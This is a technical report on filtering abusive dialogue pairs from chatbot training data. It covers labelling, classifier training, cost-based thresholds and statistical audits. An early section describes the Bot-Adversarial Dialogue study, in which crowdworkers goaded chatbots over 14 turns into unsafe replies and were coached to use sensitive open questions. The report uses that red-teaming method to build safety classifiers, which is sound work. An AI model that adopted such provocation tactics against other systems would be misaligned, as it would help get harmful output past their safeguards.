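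### Goading a chatbot into abuse

In Xu and colleagues' Bot-Adversarial Dialogue task, a crowdworker chatted live with a bot for 14 turns and tried to provoke it into unsafe replies. The worker labelled each reply as it arrived, and three other people checked the labels later. The dataset has 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

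Many workers began with profanity, which existing classifiers already detected, so their messages added little. The researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics instead. Using a regression that controlled for the workers' experience and which bot they were talking to, they estimated that the new instructions reduced the odds that a worker's message was unsafe by about 30%.

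The bots' replies became less safe. The odds of an unsafe reply doubled according to the workers in the chat, but rose by only about 21% according to the people who checked the labels later. Perhaps the new instructions also made workers quicker to see offence in an answer about a sensitive topic. Whatever the reason, the person who provoked a reply shouldn't be the only one to label it.

Workers improved with practice, both within a conversation and from one conversation to the next. Those who returned had also done better than average on their first attempt. This makes collection efficient, but a small group of people can supply much of the data, and a classifier may learn their favourite tricks. Limiting the number of conversations per worker would reduce this risk but also lower the yield.

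### Language models as raters

A language model can apply the same guide as a person for a fraction of the price. *Facilitating NSFW Text Detection in Open-Domain Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Distillation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, aimed at detecting sexual content in conversations with virtual characters. ChatGPT alone labelled about 72,000 training examples, and both ChatGPT and GPT-4 labelled the validation and test sets. When the two models disagreed, the researchers prompted them to reread their answers and correct any mistakes, then settled the remaining conflicts by hand.

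This second look raised the kappa between the two models from 0.595 to 0.801 on replies shown with their context. However, kappa here measures agreement between two models from the same company, which may make the same mistakes. The paper doesn't compare them with independent human raters.

ChatGPT seems to have flagged too many replies when it labelled them alone. It marked 26% of the replies in the training set as unsafe for work, but only 12% of the replies in the other two sets had that label after correction. If all three sets came from the same kind of conversation, more than half of ChatGPT's flags in the training set were wrong.

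Later models also tend to flag too much. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares the labels of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with existing hate-speech labels. The model labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless.

Hakimi and colleagues found that the wording of the task affected how accurately GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, flagged hostile comments. When the model gave a single verdict, people confirmed only 49% of the comments it marked as hostile. With the two-question form, they confirmed 61%. The single question apparently let the model treat any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile. Splitting the question didn't fix every error, and all the versions tested flagged far more comments about border control than people did.

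GPT-5.2's labels were still useful for training, because their quantity made up for some of their errors. GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316, and the GPT-5.2 set produced the better classifier on three of four base models.

On other subjects, recent models are about as consistent as people. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowdworkers label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All but one older model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and crowdworkers agreed with the students less often. *Who Annotates in NLP?* found that the best model matched people 79.9% of the time, and people matched each other 79.2% of the time. Neither study was about abuse, where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini tend to err by flagging harmless text.

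Language models can label most of an abuse filter's training set, but people should label the test set. If a model labelled the test set, a classifier would score higher by copying that model's mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues also found that models' labels differ mostly on texts that people disagree about, so developers can run several models over a corpus and send the pairs with conflicting labels to human raters.

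### Disagreement that remains

Even careful raters with a good guide disagree on some comments. In one of Hakimi and colleagues' examples, a commenter writes that "we" take people as they are and not as they should be, and adds "Leitkultur", a German term associated with cultural assimilation, and an emoji that suggests sarcasm. The commenter could be mocking either assimilation or tolerance, and the text doesn't make clear which. Pairs of raters agreed only 56% to 69% of the time on the most contested topics, compared with over 90% on clear ones.

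Raters also disagree because their experiences differ, so a majority vote can hide a real offence. Xu and colleagues used only English-speaking raters in the United States, and they warn that requiring several people to agree may miss offence to minority groups. Hakimi and colleagues' six raters were mostly white and all lived in Germany, although the task was to judge hostility towards immigrants. Recruiting more widely helps only if the other raters can't outvote the people a message insults.

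Developers should store every rater's answer, not just the final label. A reply that one of three raters objects to counts as abusive under SAFECONV's rule but not under a majority rule, and a developer who has the separate votes can switch rules without paying for new labels. Developers can also train a classifier on the share of raters who objected, so that a reply with two objections out of three has a target of 0.67 instead of 1.

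### The strain on raters

Hakimi and colleagues note that long exposure to hostile content carries documented psychological risks, and they give this as one reason to use language models. They told raters what the comments contained before the raters accepted the work, and let them pause or leave without penalty. They also paid £9 an hour regardless of speed, so nobody had to rush through the worst comments to earn a living. The ToxicChat researchers read the messages themselves, mainly because the messages might contain personal information.

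The sampling method also affects the strain on raters. If 2% of pairs are abusive, a rater who reads 500 random pairs a day sees about 10 abusive ones. If sampling by classifier score raises the share to 40%, the rater sees 200 a day. The project needs fewer days to collect the same number of abusive examples, but each day is much harder, so it should use the time saved to shorten shifts and mix in harmless pairs.

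## Training the classifier and combining it with the rules

Once raters have labelled a few thousand pairs, developers can train a classifier on them and run it on the pairs the rules didn't remove. They have to choose what text to give the classifier, which model to start from, how to combine its scores with the rules, and at what score to delete a pair.

### From a dialogue pair to a score

Most abuse classifiers are encoders, BERT-type models that process a whole text at once and turn it into lists of numbers. To score a pair, a program joins the context and the reply, in that order, into one sequence with a start marker at the beginning and a separator marker between them. The separator marks where the reply begins, which matters because a pair with "Nobody asked you, idiot" as the context and a civil answer as the reply is worth keeping, but not if the two messages are swapped.

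In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on 153,144 replies to tweets. Their results suggest what can go wrong when a model can't distinguish a reply from the tweet it answers. Logistic regression, a simple method, had an F1 of 0.74 when it used word counts from the reply alone. F1 fell to 0.65 when the counts also included the original tweet, possibly because a rude word counted the same whoever wrote it.

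BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the program has to shorten long dialogue histories. It should cut the oldest messages first, leave the reply whole, and use the same method in training and filtering.

The encoder produces a list of numbers for every token. The list for the start marker, **h**, has 768 numbers in the standard BERT and depends on the entire sequence. A final layer turns it into a score:

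*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)).

Here **w** is a list of 768 weights and *b* is a single number, both learned during training. The formula converts any total to a value between 0 and 1.

### Training when most pairs are harmless

Each training pair has a label *y*, which is 1 for abusive and 0 for harmless. Training adjusts the encoder and the final layer to lower the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all pairs:

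L = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)].

Only the left-hand term counts for an abusive pair, and only the right-hand term for a harmless one. With the invented scores from the start of the report, the loss is 0.04 for "Nobody asked you, idiot" (scored 0.96), 0.60 for the remark about the dog (0.55), and 0.36 for Jo's compliment (0.30). The remark about the dog therefore changes the model most.

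Xu and colleagues first trained their encoders to predict hidden words in Reddit threads. They then trained the encoders on the safety labels and stopped when F1 for unsafe messages peaked on a validation set, which is labelled data that developers keep out of training and use for decisions like this one.

If only 5% of pairs are abusive, harmless pairs dominate the average loss. Developers often compensate by multiplying the abusive term by a class weight *c*:

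L = −[*c* *y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)].

There are 19 harmless pairs for every abusive one, so giving each abusive pair a weight of 19 makes the two classes count equally. Adding examples of the rarer class has a similar effect. Alharthi and colleagues balanced their training data this way, using synthetic examples.

Weighting changes what a score means. For pairs with a true probability *p* of being abusive, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

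*s* = *cp* / (*cp* + 1 − *p*).

With a weight of 19 on abusive examples, a pair that has a 5% chance of being abusive gets a score of 0.5, and a score of 0.9 means a 32% chance. Adding extra abusive examples to the training set inflates scores in the same way. Half of the 20 million Reddit comments that Khatri and colleagues trained on were labeled "sensitive", a far higher share than in most corpora. It's safer to treat scores as a ranking and set the threshold afterwards on data with a known base rate.

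### From word counts to encoders

Amazon's Alexa Prize team needed a filter for both training data and live replies. In *Conversational AI* (2018), Ram, Prasad and colleagues report that broad keyword lists had poor precision and carefully chosen ones had poor recall. They also trained classifiers on n-grams, which are short runs of words, with these best results:

| Kind of reply | Accuracy | Recall |
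|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Over 97% | 90% |
| Racially offensive | 96% | 70% |
| Insulting | 93% | 40% |

The accuracy for insults is high only because few of the test replies were insults. N-grams work well for detecting profanity because the offensive word is itself the evidence. But an insult like "My dog could build a straighter one" contains no short run of words that is typical of insults.

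Later in 2018, Khatri and colleagues, from the same team, used a BiLSTM, a neural network that processes the words both forwards and backwards. They compared it with their word list on a set of messages to chatbots, where 26% of the messages were sensitive.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of over 800 words | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| BiLSTM trained on Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 41.0% |
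| BiLSTM trained on 20 million Reddit comments | 90.1% | 92.0% |

Changing the training data more than doubled the network's recall. The version trained on Reddit data still missed "You've done so well for someone with your education level." It also flagged 3% of harmless messages, so in a corpus where 5% of messages are sensitive, its precision would be about 62%.

These classifiers judged one message at a time. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), the team's report on its next competition, says the task is difficult partly because some messages become offensive only in context.

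BERT appeared in 2018 and soon replaced earlier neural networks, partly because its pretraining reduces the number of labelled examples it needs. In *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, on 2,000 labelled examples. It correctly classified 75% of the pairs in a test set where 46% were unsafe. This accuracy is modest, but the task was broad and included bad medical advice as well as insults.

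### Matching data helped more than context

Xu and colleagues tested how much a classifier improves when it is trained on the kind of conversation it will classify. They trained all the classifiers on Wikipedia comments and on the offensive messages that Dinan and colleagues had paid people to write. They also trained some on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, in which people goaded chatbots into abusive replies. The last column gives F1 for unsafe messages in adversarial test conversations.

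| Classifier | Parameters | Adversarial dialogues in training? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 256 million | No | 61.0 |
| Larger | 622 million | No | 60.7 |
| Larger, with machine-labelled Reddit and chat data | 622 million | No | 61.5 |
| Larger, last message only | 622 million | Yes | 78.3 |
| Larger, with context | 622 million | Yes | 80.8 |

An F1 of 61 is poor on this test. Of the 2,598 messages, 944 were offensive, so a classifier that flagged every message would score 53.

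Training on adversarial dialogues raised F1 by 17.6 points. Adding context raised it by another 2.5, though some of that gain could be chance because the test messages came from only 191 conversations. Without those dialogues, the larger classifier did no better than the standard one, and adding machine-labelled Reddit messages and chats raised F1 by less than a point, so neither classifier size nor the amount of text explains the improvement.

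The extra data hardly changed results elsewhere. F1 on Wikipedia comments fell from 84.8 to 83.3, so a developer who tested only on Wikipedia would have seen no reason to collect the dialogues.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary chatbot logs. They trained separate versions of RoBERTa on several datasets and tested each on messages people had sent to Vicuna.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
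|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna messages (about 5,000) | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 |
| ConvAbuse, conversations between people and chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 |
| A combination of outside datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 |
| Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 |

Combining the outside datasets gave a worse result than using ConvAbuse alone. Users of assistants often ask politely for something toxic, such as a ranking of races by IQ, and arguments between Wikipedia editors contain few such requests.

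Other evidence for context is mixed. Alharthi and colleagues got an F1 of 0.70 from BERT both on the reply alone and with the parent tweet added. But their labels came from Perspective, which normally scores a text on its own, so the parent tweet could do little to help predict them. F1 rose to 0.82 when they added other features, but these included the reply's own sentiment, so the rise doesn't show that context helped.

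Average scores can also hide the cases that depend on context. If only one abusive reply in thirty looks harmless on its own, as "They sure do" does, adding context can't raise recall by much. Context takes little extra computation, so it makes sense to include it from the start. Most of the labelling budget should still go on pairs from the corpus that the filter will clean.

### Encoders, moderation models and general language models

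A developer in 2026 can also use a general language model to identify toxic text, without training anything. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compares seven such models with smaller classifiers on 1.25 million news comments, 7.6% of which crowd raters had labeled toxic. In the rows marked "same number", each model flags about as many comments as the raters did, which makes the models easier to compare.

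| Model | Toxic comments found | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, its own verdict | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, its own verdict | 65.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, same number | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same number | 35.6% | 5.3% |
| Detoxify, same number | 54.2% | 3.8% |
| CardiffNLP's offensive-language encoder, same number | 56.1% | 3.6% |
| One human rater, judged against the others | 59.5% | 6.5% |

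Two encoders found 73% of the toxic comments in this collection, but they had been trained partly on labels from it. This is another case where the training and test data match, so the result overstates how well the encoders would do on a new corpus.

If a developer had used Haiku's verdicts to clean these comments, almost four in five deletions would have been wrong by the raters' standard. Other standards are also reasonable, and this one favors encoders trained on similar crowd labels. But some of the language models' errors are hard to defend. Haiku flagged 12% of harmless comments without "you" and 51% of harmless comments with four or more second-person words. That would be a serious fault in dialogue, where people constantly address each other. However, Yue found no such effect from a second-person word in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations.

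Showing Haiku the earlier comment didn't make it more lenient. It flagged 30.9% of replies with the earlier comment in view, compared with 22.3% of all comments without it. Human raters were more lenient when they saw the earlier comment. New raters who saw it called 1.2% of a sample of the replies toxic, while the original raters, who had seen each reply alone, had called 7.2% toxic.

Moderation models also struggle with context. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues collected labels from members of the groups each post was about. Existing tools, including OpenAI's Moderation service, averaged 63.6% accuracy overall and 59.6% on posts with a surrounding conversation. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so labeling every post harmless would have scored around 60%. The researchers also fine-tuned an open 8-billion-parameter model on their labels, and it beat every existing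 tool they tested, by 5.5% overall and 9% on posts with context. A language model wrote the posts and the conversations, so results on real threads may differ.

A large model can also label data for a small one. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had GPT-4o label 125,000 Reddit comments in six languages, using the thread as context. A smaller language model fine-tuned on those labels kept much of GPT-4o's performance and needed far less computing. The task was hard, however, and even GPT-4o left much room for improvement. In tests on attacks against chatbots, encoders were weaker when the harm was spread over several turns, so *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) recommends them as low-compute first-line filters.

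Classifying every example with a language model is too expensive for large corpora. Hakimi and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per comment to use GPT-5.2. At that rate, a million pairs would cost about $1,100, which many projects can afford, but the 1.5 billion examples in Xu and colleagues' pretraining data would cost $1.6 million. A sensible default is an encoder trained on pairs from the corpus, with a language model helping to label the training set and checking pairs that score near the threshold.

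### Three ways to combine the stages

Developers can delete a pair if either the rules or the classifier flags it. This finds the most abuse, but it also deletes every harmless pair that either stage flags by mistake. A pipeline that deletes rule matches and then runs the classifier on the rest works this way.

Ajayi and colleagues applied the same principle by running one classifier on the reply alone and on the whole pair, and accepting the pair as safe only if both inputs passed. This catches more unsafe replies, but it also rejects replies that look rude alone but are friendly in context.

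Another option is to delete a pair only if both the rules and the classifier flag it. This keeps "We have one cow and six hens" when an overly broad word list flags it but the classifier doesn't. However, abuse made of ordinary words always stays in the data, because no rule matches it.

The third option is to run the classifier only on pairs the rules flag, and delete those it also flags. With the same list and threshold, this deletes the same pairs as requiring both to flag a pair, but the classifier has fewer pairs to process. Because the classifier checks each match, developers can use a much broader list, including words such as "cow" that would be too risky if every match were deleted automatically. Recall still can't exceed that of the list alone. With Khatri and colleagues' list of over 800 words, it couldn't exceed 24.6% on their test messages.

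A fast classifier with a low threshold is better than a word list for selecting the pairs a language model will judge, because it can catch abuse that contains no listed words. If the classifier selected 100,000 of a million pairs, running the language model would cost about $110 instead of the $1,100 needed to judge them all.

### A million pairs

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pairs, 5% of them abusive. The rules match 40% of the abusive pairs and 0.5% of the clean ones, and the pipeline deletes every match. The classifier then flags 80% of the remaining abusive pairs and 2% of the remaining clean ones.

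| | Abusive pairs | Clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Rules delete | 20,000 | 4,750 |
| Classifier deletes | 24,000 | 18,905 |
| Left in the corpus | 6,000 | 926,345 |

Together the stages delete 44,000 of the 50,000 abusive pairs, a recall of 88%. They delete 67,655 pairs in all, so precision is 65%. Of the 932,345 pairs left, 0.64% are abusive.

The classifier's 80% recall is the weakest assumption in this calculation, because developers usually measure recall on a sample of all abuse, including the obvious insults that the rules delete first. If the classifier catches only 50% of the abuse that the rules leave, it deletes 15,000 abusive pairs instead of 24,000. Overall recall falls to 70% and precision to 60%, and 1.6% of the remaining pairs are abusive, two and a half times the share at 80% recall.

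Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that the drop can be even larger. Their Wikipedia-trained classifier caught 41.0% of all sensitive messages, and their word list caught 24.6%. If the classifier caught everything the list did, it caught only 22% of the messages the list missed (16.4 of 75.4 percentage points). By the same calculation, the Reddit-trained classifier caught at least 89% of those messages. Developers should therefore measure a classifier's recall on pairs that have already passed the rules.

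To compare the ways of combining the stages, we also need to know how the classifier would judge the pairs that the rules match. Suppose it would flag 95% of the abusive ones and 20% of the clean ones, as well as 80% of the abusive pairs that the rules miss.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Abuse among kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 40% | 81% | 3.1% |
| Classifier alone | 86% | 68% | 0.75% |
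| Delete if either flags | 88% | 65% | 0.64% |
| Delete only if both flag, or rules nominate | 38% | 95% | 3.2% |

Requiring both the rules and the classifier to flag a pair before deleting it is far too cautious for cleaning a corpus, since 62% of the abuse stays. The choice between using the classifier alone and deleting any pair that either one flags is closer, because the second option removes another 1,000 abusive pairs but also another 3,800 clean ones.

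The rules also save little computing here, because they delete only 2.5% of the pairs before the classifier runs. Rules against advertisements, stock phrases and very short replies can save much more. For abuse, a good compromise is to let a listed word delete a pair outright only if people have read a sample of its matches and found almost no mistakes. The other listed words can lower the classifier score needed to delete a pair, for example from 0.5 to 0.3, so that deletion still requires some evidence of abuse from the classifier.

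### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *M* be the cost of keeping an abusive pair and *D* the cost of deleting a clean one. If a pair has probability *p* of being abusive, keeping it has an expected cost of *pM*, and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Deleting is better when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *M*).

If missing an abusive pair is four times as bad as losing a clean one, the filter should delete every pair with more than a 20% chance of being abusive. A score threshold of 0.2 would delete too many pairs, because class weights and selective sampling make scores higher than the true probabilities. Developers can instead choose a threshold by counting errors at several values on a validation set.

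Here are invented counts for the 975,250 pairs that the rules left in the example above.

| Threshold | Abusive pairs kept | Clean pairs deleted | Total cost if *M* = *D* | Total cost if *M* = 4*D* | Total cost if *M* = 20*D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15,000 | 3,781 | **18,781** | 63,781 | 303,781 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 18,905 | 24,905 | **42,905** | 138,905 |
| 0.2 | 2,400 | 56,715 | 59,115 | 66,315 | **104,715** |

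The lowest value in each column is in bold. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 deletes another 9,000 abusive pairs and 15,124 clean ones, or 1.7 clean pairs for each abusive pair. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 deletes 10.5 clean pairs for each abusive pair. Of these three thresholds, 0.5 is best if missing an abusive pair is between 1.7 and 10.5 times as bad as losing a clean one, so choosing it doesn't require agreement on an exact ratio.

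The same calculation works for a real classifier. In Yue's comparison, Detoxify found 35% of toxic comments and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.6. At a lower threshold, where it flagged as many comments as the raters did, it found 54% of toxic comments and flagged 3.8% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold deletes about 15,000 more toxic comments and 24,000 more harmless ones per million comments, so it is worthwhile if missing a toxic comment is more than 1.6 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

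How much harm each kind of error does depends on the project. A project that starts with 79 million raw conversations, as LCCC did, can lose many clean ones and still have enough. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 carefully written dialogues, each deletion matters more, and a person can review the doubtful pairs instead. Losing a civil answer to an insult also does more harm than losing another "me too". A developer who can't quantify these harms can set a limit, such as 1% abuse among the kept pairs, and choose the highest threshold that meets it. In the invented example that is 0.5, which leaves 0.64%, since 0.8 leaves 1.6%.

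All these counts come from a limited number of labels. In the example, a random validation set of 2,000 pairs drawn after the rules have run would contain only about 60 abusive ones, too few to choose between thresholds that perform similarly. Labelling extra high-scoring pairs and correcting for the uneven sampling also helps here.

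## Auditing what the filter kept and removed

Developers choose a threshold by comparing results on one set of labels, so the chosen threshold usually performs a little better on those labels than on the rest of the corpus. After the filter has run, people should therefore read a fresh sample of its decisions, including pairs it kept.

### Why reading the removed pairs isn't enough

Labeling a few hundred removed pairs gives a good estimate of the filter's precision, but not of how much abuse it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this limit for any procedure that selects items from a large collection. For example, two corpora could have the same labels on their removed pairs, while every kept pair is harmless in one and abusive in the other. An auditor who reads only the removed pairs can't distinguish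 the two by any calculation on those labels.

A filter can classify most comments correctly and still miss most of the toxic ones. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter from ten words typical of toxic comments and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. It classified nearly 95% of them correctly, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic, but it found only 33% of the toxic comments. Filtering reduced the toxic share from 5.9% to 4.1%.

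### An audit of a million pairs

A basic audit has six steps.

1. Freeze the rules, the classifier and the threshold.
2. Divide the corpus into removed pairs, borderline pairs that scored just below the threshold, and the other kept pairs.
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Shuffle the samples together and hide the scores and groups from the raters, who label the pairs under the project's policy.
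5. Multiply the abusive share of each sample by the size of its group.
6. Report the results with confidence intervals.

Raters don't see the filter's decisions because someone who knows that the filter removed a pair may look for a reason to agree. The filter stays unchanged during the audit because the results apply only to the version that made those decisions. Developers can use the missed insults to improve the filter, but, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress, they then need new labels to test the improved version.

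Here is an invented audit of the million pairs from the previous section, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Group | Pairs in corpus | Pairs read | Abusive pairs in sample | Estimated abusive pairs in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 67,655 | 400 | 260 | 43,976 |
| Kept, score 0.2 to 0.5 | 41,410 | 400 | 35 | 3,623 |
| Kept, score below 0.2 | 890,935 | 1,200 | 3 | 2,227 |

The filter removed about 43,976 abusive pairs and kept 5,850, so its estimated recall is 88%. The false omission rate is 5,850 out of 932,345 kept pairs, or 0.63%. Without the weighting in step 5, the rate would appear to be 38 out of 1,600, or 2.4%, because the audit oversampled borderline pairs.

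Reading extra borderline pairs makes the estimate more precise. In simulations on the news comments, Wei and colleagues found that sampling by classifier score could halve the number of labels needed to estimate the toxic share of the kept comments. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its abusive share. In the invented corpus, about a fifth of the labels for kept pairs should go to the borderline group. Developers don't know *p* in advance, but they can estimate it from a small pilot sample of each group.

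A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias its results, because people label the examples and the weights count each group in proportion to its true size.

### Putting an interval on recall

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a single recall estimate can be too high or too low depending on which documents were sampled. If the audit were repeated many times, a method for computing 95% confidence intervals would produce intervals that contain the true recall at least 95% of the time.

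The weakest estimate in the table is the 3 abusive pairs out of 1,200. Its interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.73%, or 460 to 6,500 abusive pairs in that group. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works badly with such small counts, so developers should use an exact binomial interval, which most statistics packages provide.

Developers can calculate a lower limit on recall by combining the worst plausible value for each group. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the groups, so that all the limits hold together at least 95% of the time. For this audit, their method gives a lower limit of 77%. The best single estimate is still 88%, but 2,000 labels are too few to rule out a noticeably worse filter.

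### What zero in 300 means

Suppose people read 300 kept pairs and find no abuse. If the true abusive share is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

Nearly 1% of the kept pairs could still be abusive, or about 9,300 pairs in the invented corpus. When a sample of *n* pairs contains no abuse, the upper 95% confidence limit on the abusive share is roughly 3/*n*.

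The upper limit on how many relevant sentences a filter missed rises quickly if readers find even one in the sample. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter leaves 70,000 sentences unselected and people read 300 of them. With 97.5% confidence, the filter has missed at most 853 relevant sentences if the readers find none, 1,287 if they find one and 1,668 if they find two.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires labeling about 3,000 pairs and finding no abuse. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that any valid method needs roughly twice as many labels to halve the limit on misses in the same pool.

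Most projects should settle for an upper limit on a low rate, because measuring the rate precisely takes more labels. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value requires labeling 9,508 randomly chosen examples, and a rate of 0.1% requires 95,941.

A low upper limit on missed abuse doesn't guarantee high recall. If 1% of a corpus is abusive, and an audit shows that missed abuse makes up at most 0.5% of the corpus, the filter may have missed half of the abuse. Developers need the sample of removed pairs to estimate how much abuse the filter caught.

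Raters also miss some abuse. If they recognise only 80% of abusive pairs, developers should divide the upper limit on the share of kept pairs that are abusive by 0.8, which raises a limit of 1% to 1.25%. Raters who mark harmless kept pairs as abusive make this limit more cautious. Marking harmless removed pairs as abusive is more dangerous, because it makes the filter's precision and recall look better than they are.

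Audits of this kind are practical. Wei and colleagues labelled about 400 comments from each of six Reddit forums to estimate how many personal attacks the moderators had missed. On r/politics, 7.0% of the visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed at most 9.9% of all attacks. On r/legaladvice, 1.5% of the visible comments were attacks, and moderators had removed at most 83.6%. The removal rates are upper limits because the researchers couldn't read the deleted comments and counted every deletion as correct. The gap between the two forums is still large enough to matter to anyone who assumes that Reddit's moderators have already cleaned its threads.

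### One miss in 2,000 conversations

The maintainers of *sharetrawl*, a collection of publicly shared chatbot conversations, screened it in September 2026 with a cascade of two language models. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 243,997 conversations and classified 151,783 as harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the rest out of 100 and flagged the 14,998 that reached 50, or 6.15% of the original 243,997.

The maintainers then checked what the first stage had missed by having Opus score 2,000 of the conversations that GLM had rejected. Opus flagged one. At that rate, GLM would have missed about 76 flaggable conversations among the 151,783, or 429 at the top of the 95% interval (0.28%).

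The maintainers call the resulting 0.05% a "false-negative rate", but it is a false omission rate. A false-negative rate is the share of harmful conversations that the filter missed:

76 / (14,998 + 76) = 0.5%.

That is ten times the published figure. The first stage's recall is therefore about 99.5%, or 97.2% if it missed 429 harmful conversations. Both results are excellent, but the wrong name could mislead readers about a worse filter. For example, if GLM had rejected every conversation, it would have missed all the harmful ones, yet only about 6% of its rejections would have been wrong.

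This recall is measured against Opus's judgements, so if both models overlook the same kind of insult, the check counts it as harmless. Opus also cleared 77,216 of the conversations that GLM had passed to it, and the published audit doesn't cover those decisions or the 14,998 flags. The maintainers acknowledge that the labels are model judgements with no human annotation.

The result also mostly concerns content other than abuse. Opus could put a conversation in several categories, and it labelled 12,564 of the flagged conversations as misinformation but only 2,424 under the main category for hate and harassment. Recall for that category would be 97% if all 76 missed conversations belonged there, and 85% if all 429 did. One miss is too few to tell how the missed conversations were distributed across categories.

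Human labels would fill much of this gap. In the trial for ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues counted a message as toxic only if at least three of four researchers agreed. A similar panel could read conversations that GLM rejected, that Opus cleared and that Opus flagged, taking a few hundred from each group and extra samples from the hate and harassment category.

### Detectors that disagree

Sharetrawl's maintainers also ran several detectors on individual turns, including Llama Guard, a Meta model that checks text against a written safety policy.

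| Detector | When it flags a turn | Turns flagged | Share of turns scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Toxicity score of at least 0.5 | 1.69% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | The service's own verdict | 2.79% | 57.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Probability of "unsafe" of at least 0.9 | 4.80% | 79.9% |

These percentages can't show which detector is the most accurate, or even the strictest, because each has its own threshold and definition of harm. OpenAI Moderation was also still processing the files in order, so the turns it had scored came disproportionately from some platforms.

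Detoxify and Llama Guard are easier to compare because they have the same coverage. Detoxify flagged 33,645 turns and Llama Guard flagged 95,373. Assuming they scored the same turns, at least 61,728 of Llama Guard's flags, or 65%, were on turns that Detoxify did not flag. The disagreement is larger unless Llama Guard flagged every turn that Detoxify did.

Adjusting thresholds wouldn't remove the disagreement. *ShareChat*, the dataset that sharetrawl extends, has separate results for users and chatbots, with Detoxify's threshold at 0.1.

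| | Detoxify | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| User turns flagged | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot turns flagged | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Detoxify flagged user turns more than twice as often as chatbot turns, while OpenAI's classifier flagged chatbot turns slightly more often. Raising Detoxify's threshold until it flagged 2.9% of user turns would make it flag even fewer chatbot turns, widening the gap between the two classifiers on those turns.

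Different definitions probably explain part of this. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. That would raise its count for users if they swear more than chatbots do. OpenAI's service also covers subjects such as sexual content, which a chatbot can produce without profanity.

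The choice of detector changes which chatbot appears most toxic. Detoxify flagged Claude's turns most often, at 6.4%. OpenAI Moderation flagged Grok's most often, at 6.3%, and flagged only 3.1% of Claude's. The Claude sample was small (946 conversations), so neither ranking is reliable enough to compare the companies.

A developer with two detectors can sample separately from the turns that both flag, the turns that only one flags and the turns that neither flags. Turns that only one detector flags are an easy place to find missed abuse, since most of those that Zhao and colleagues read in WildChat were toxic. The audit still needs a sample of the turns that neither detector flagged, because a turn can be toxic even if both detectors miss it.

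### Perspective and what its scores mean

For almost a decade, researchers avoided choosing between detectors by all using the Perspective API. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched this free tool in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion.

Language-model developers soon adopted Perspective too. Lucy Vasserman, Jigsaw's engineering head, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to grade language models in 61.

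It's a poor fit for dialogue because it ignores the message that a reply answers. Hartmann and colleagues also report that it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its documentation. A long reply with a polite opening and an insult in its last sentence can therefore be scored on the opening alone.

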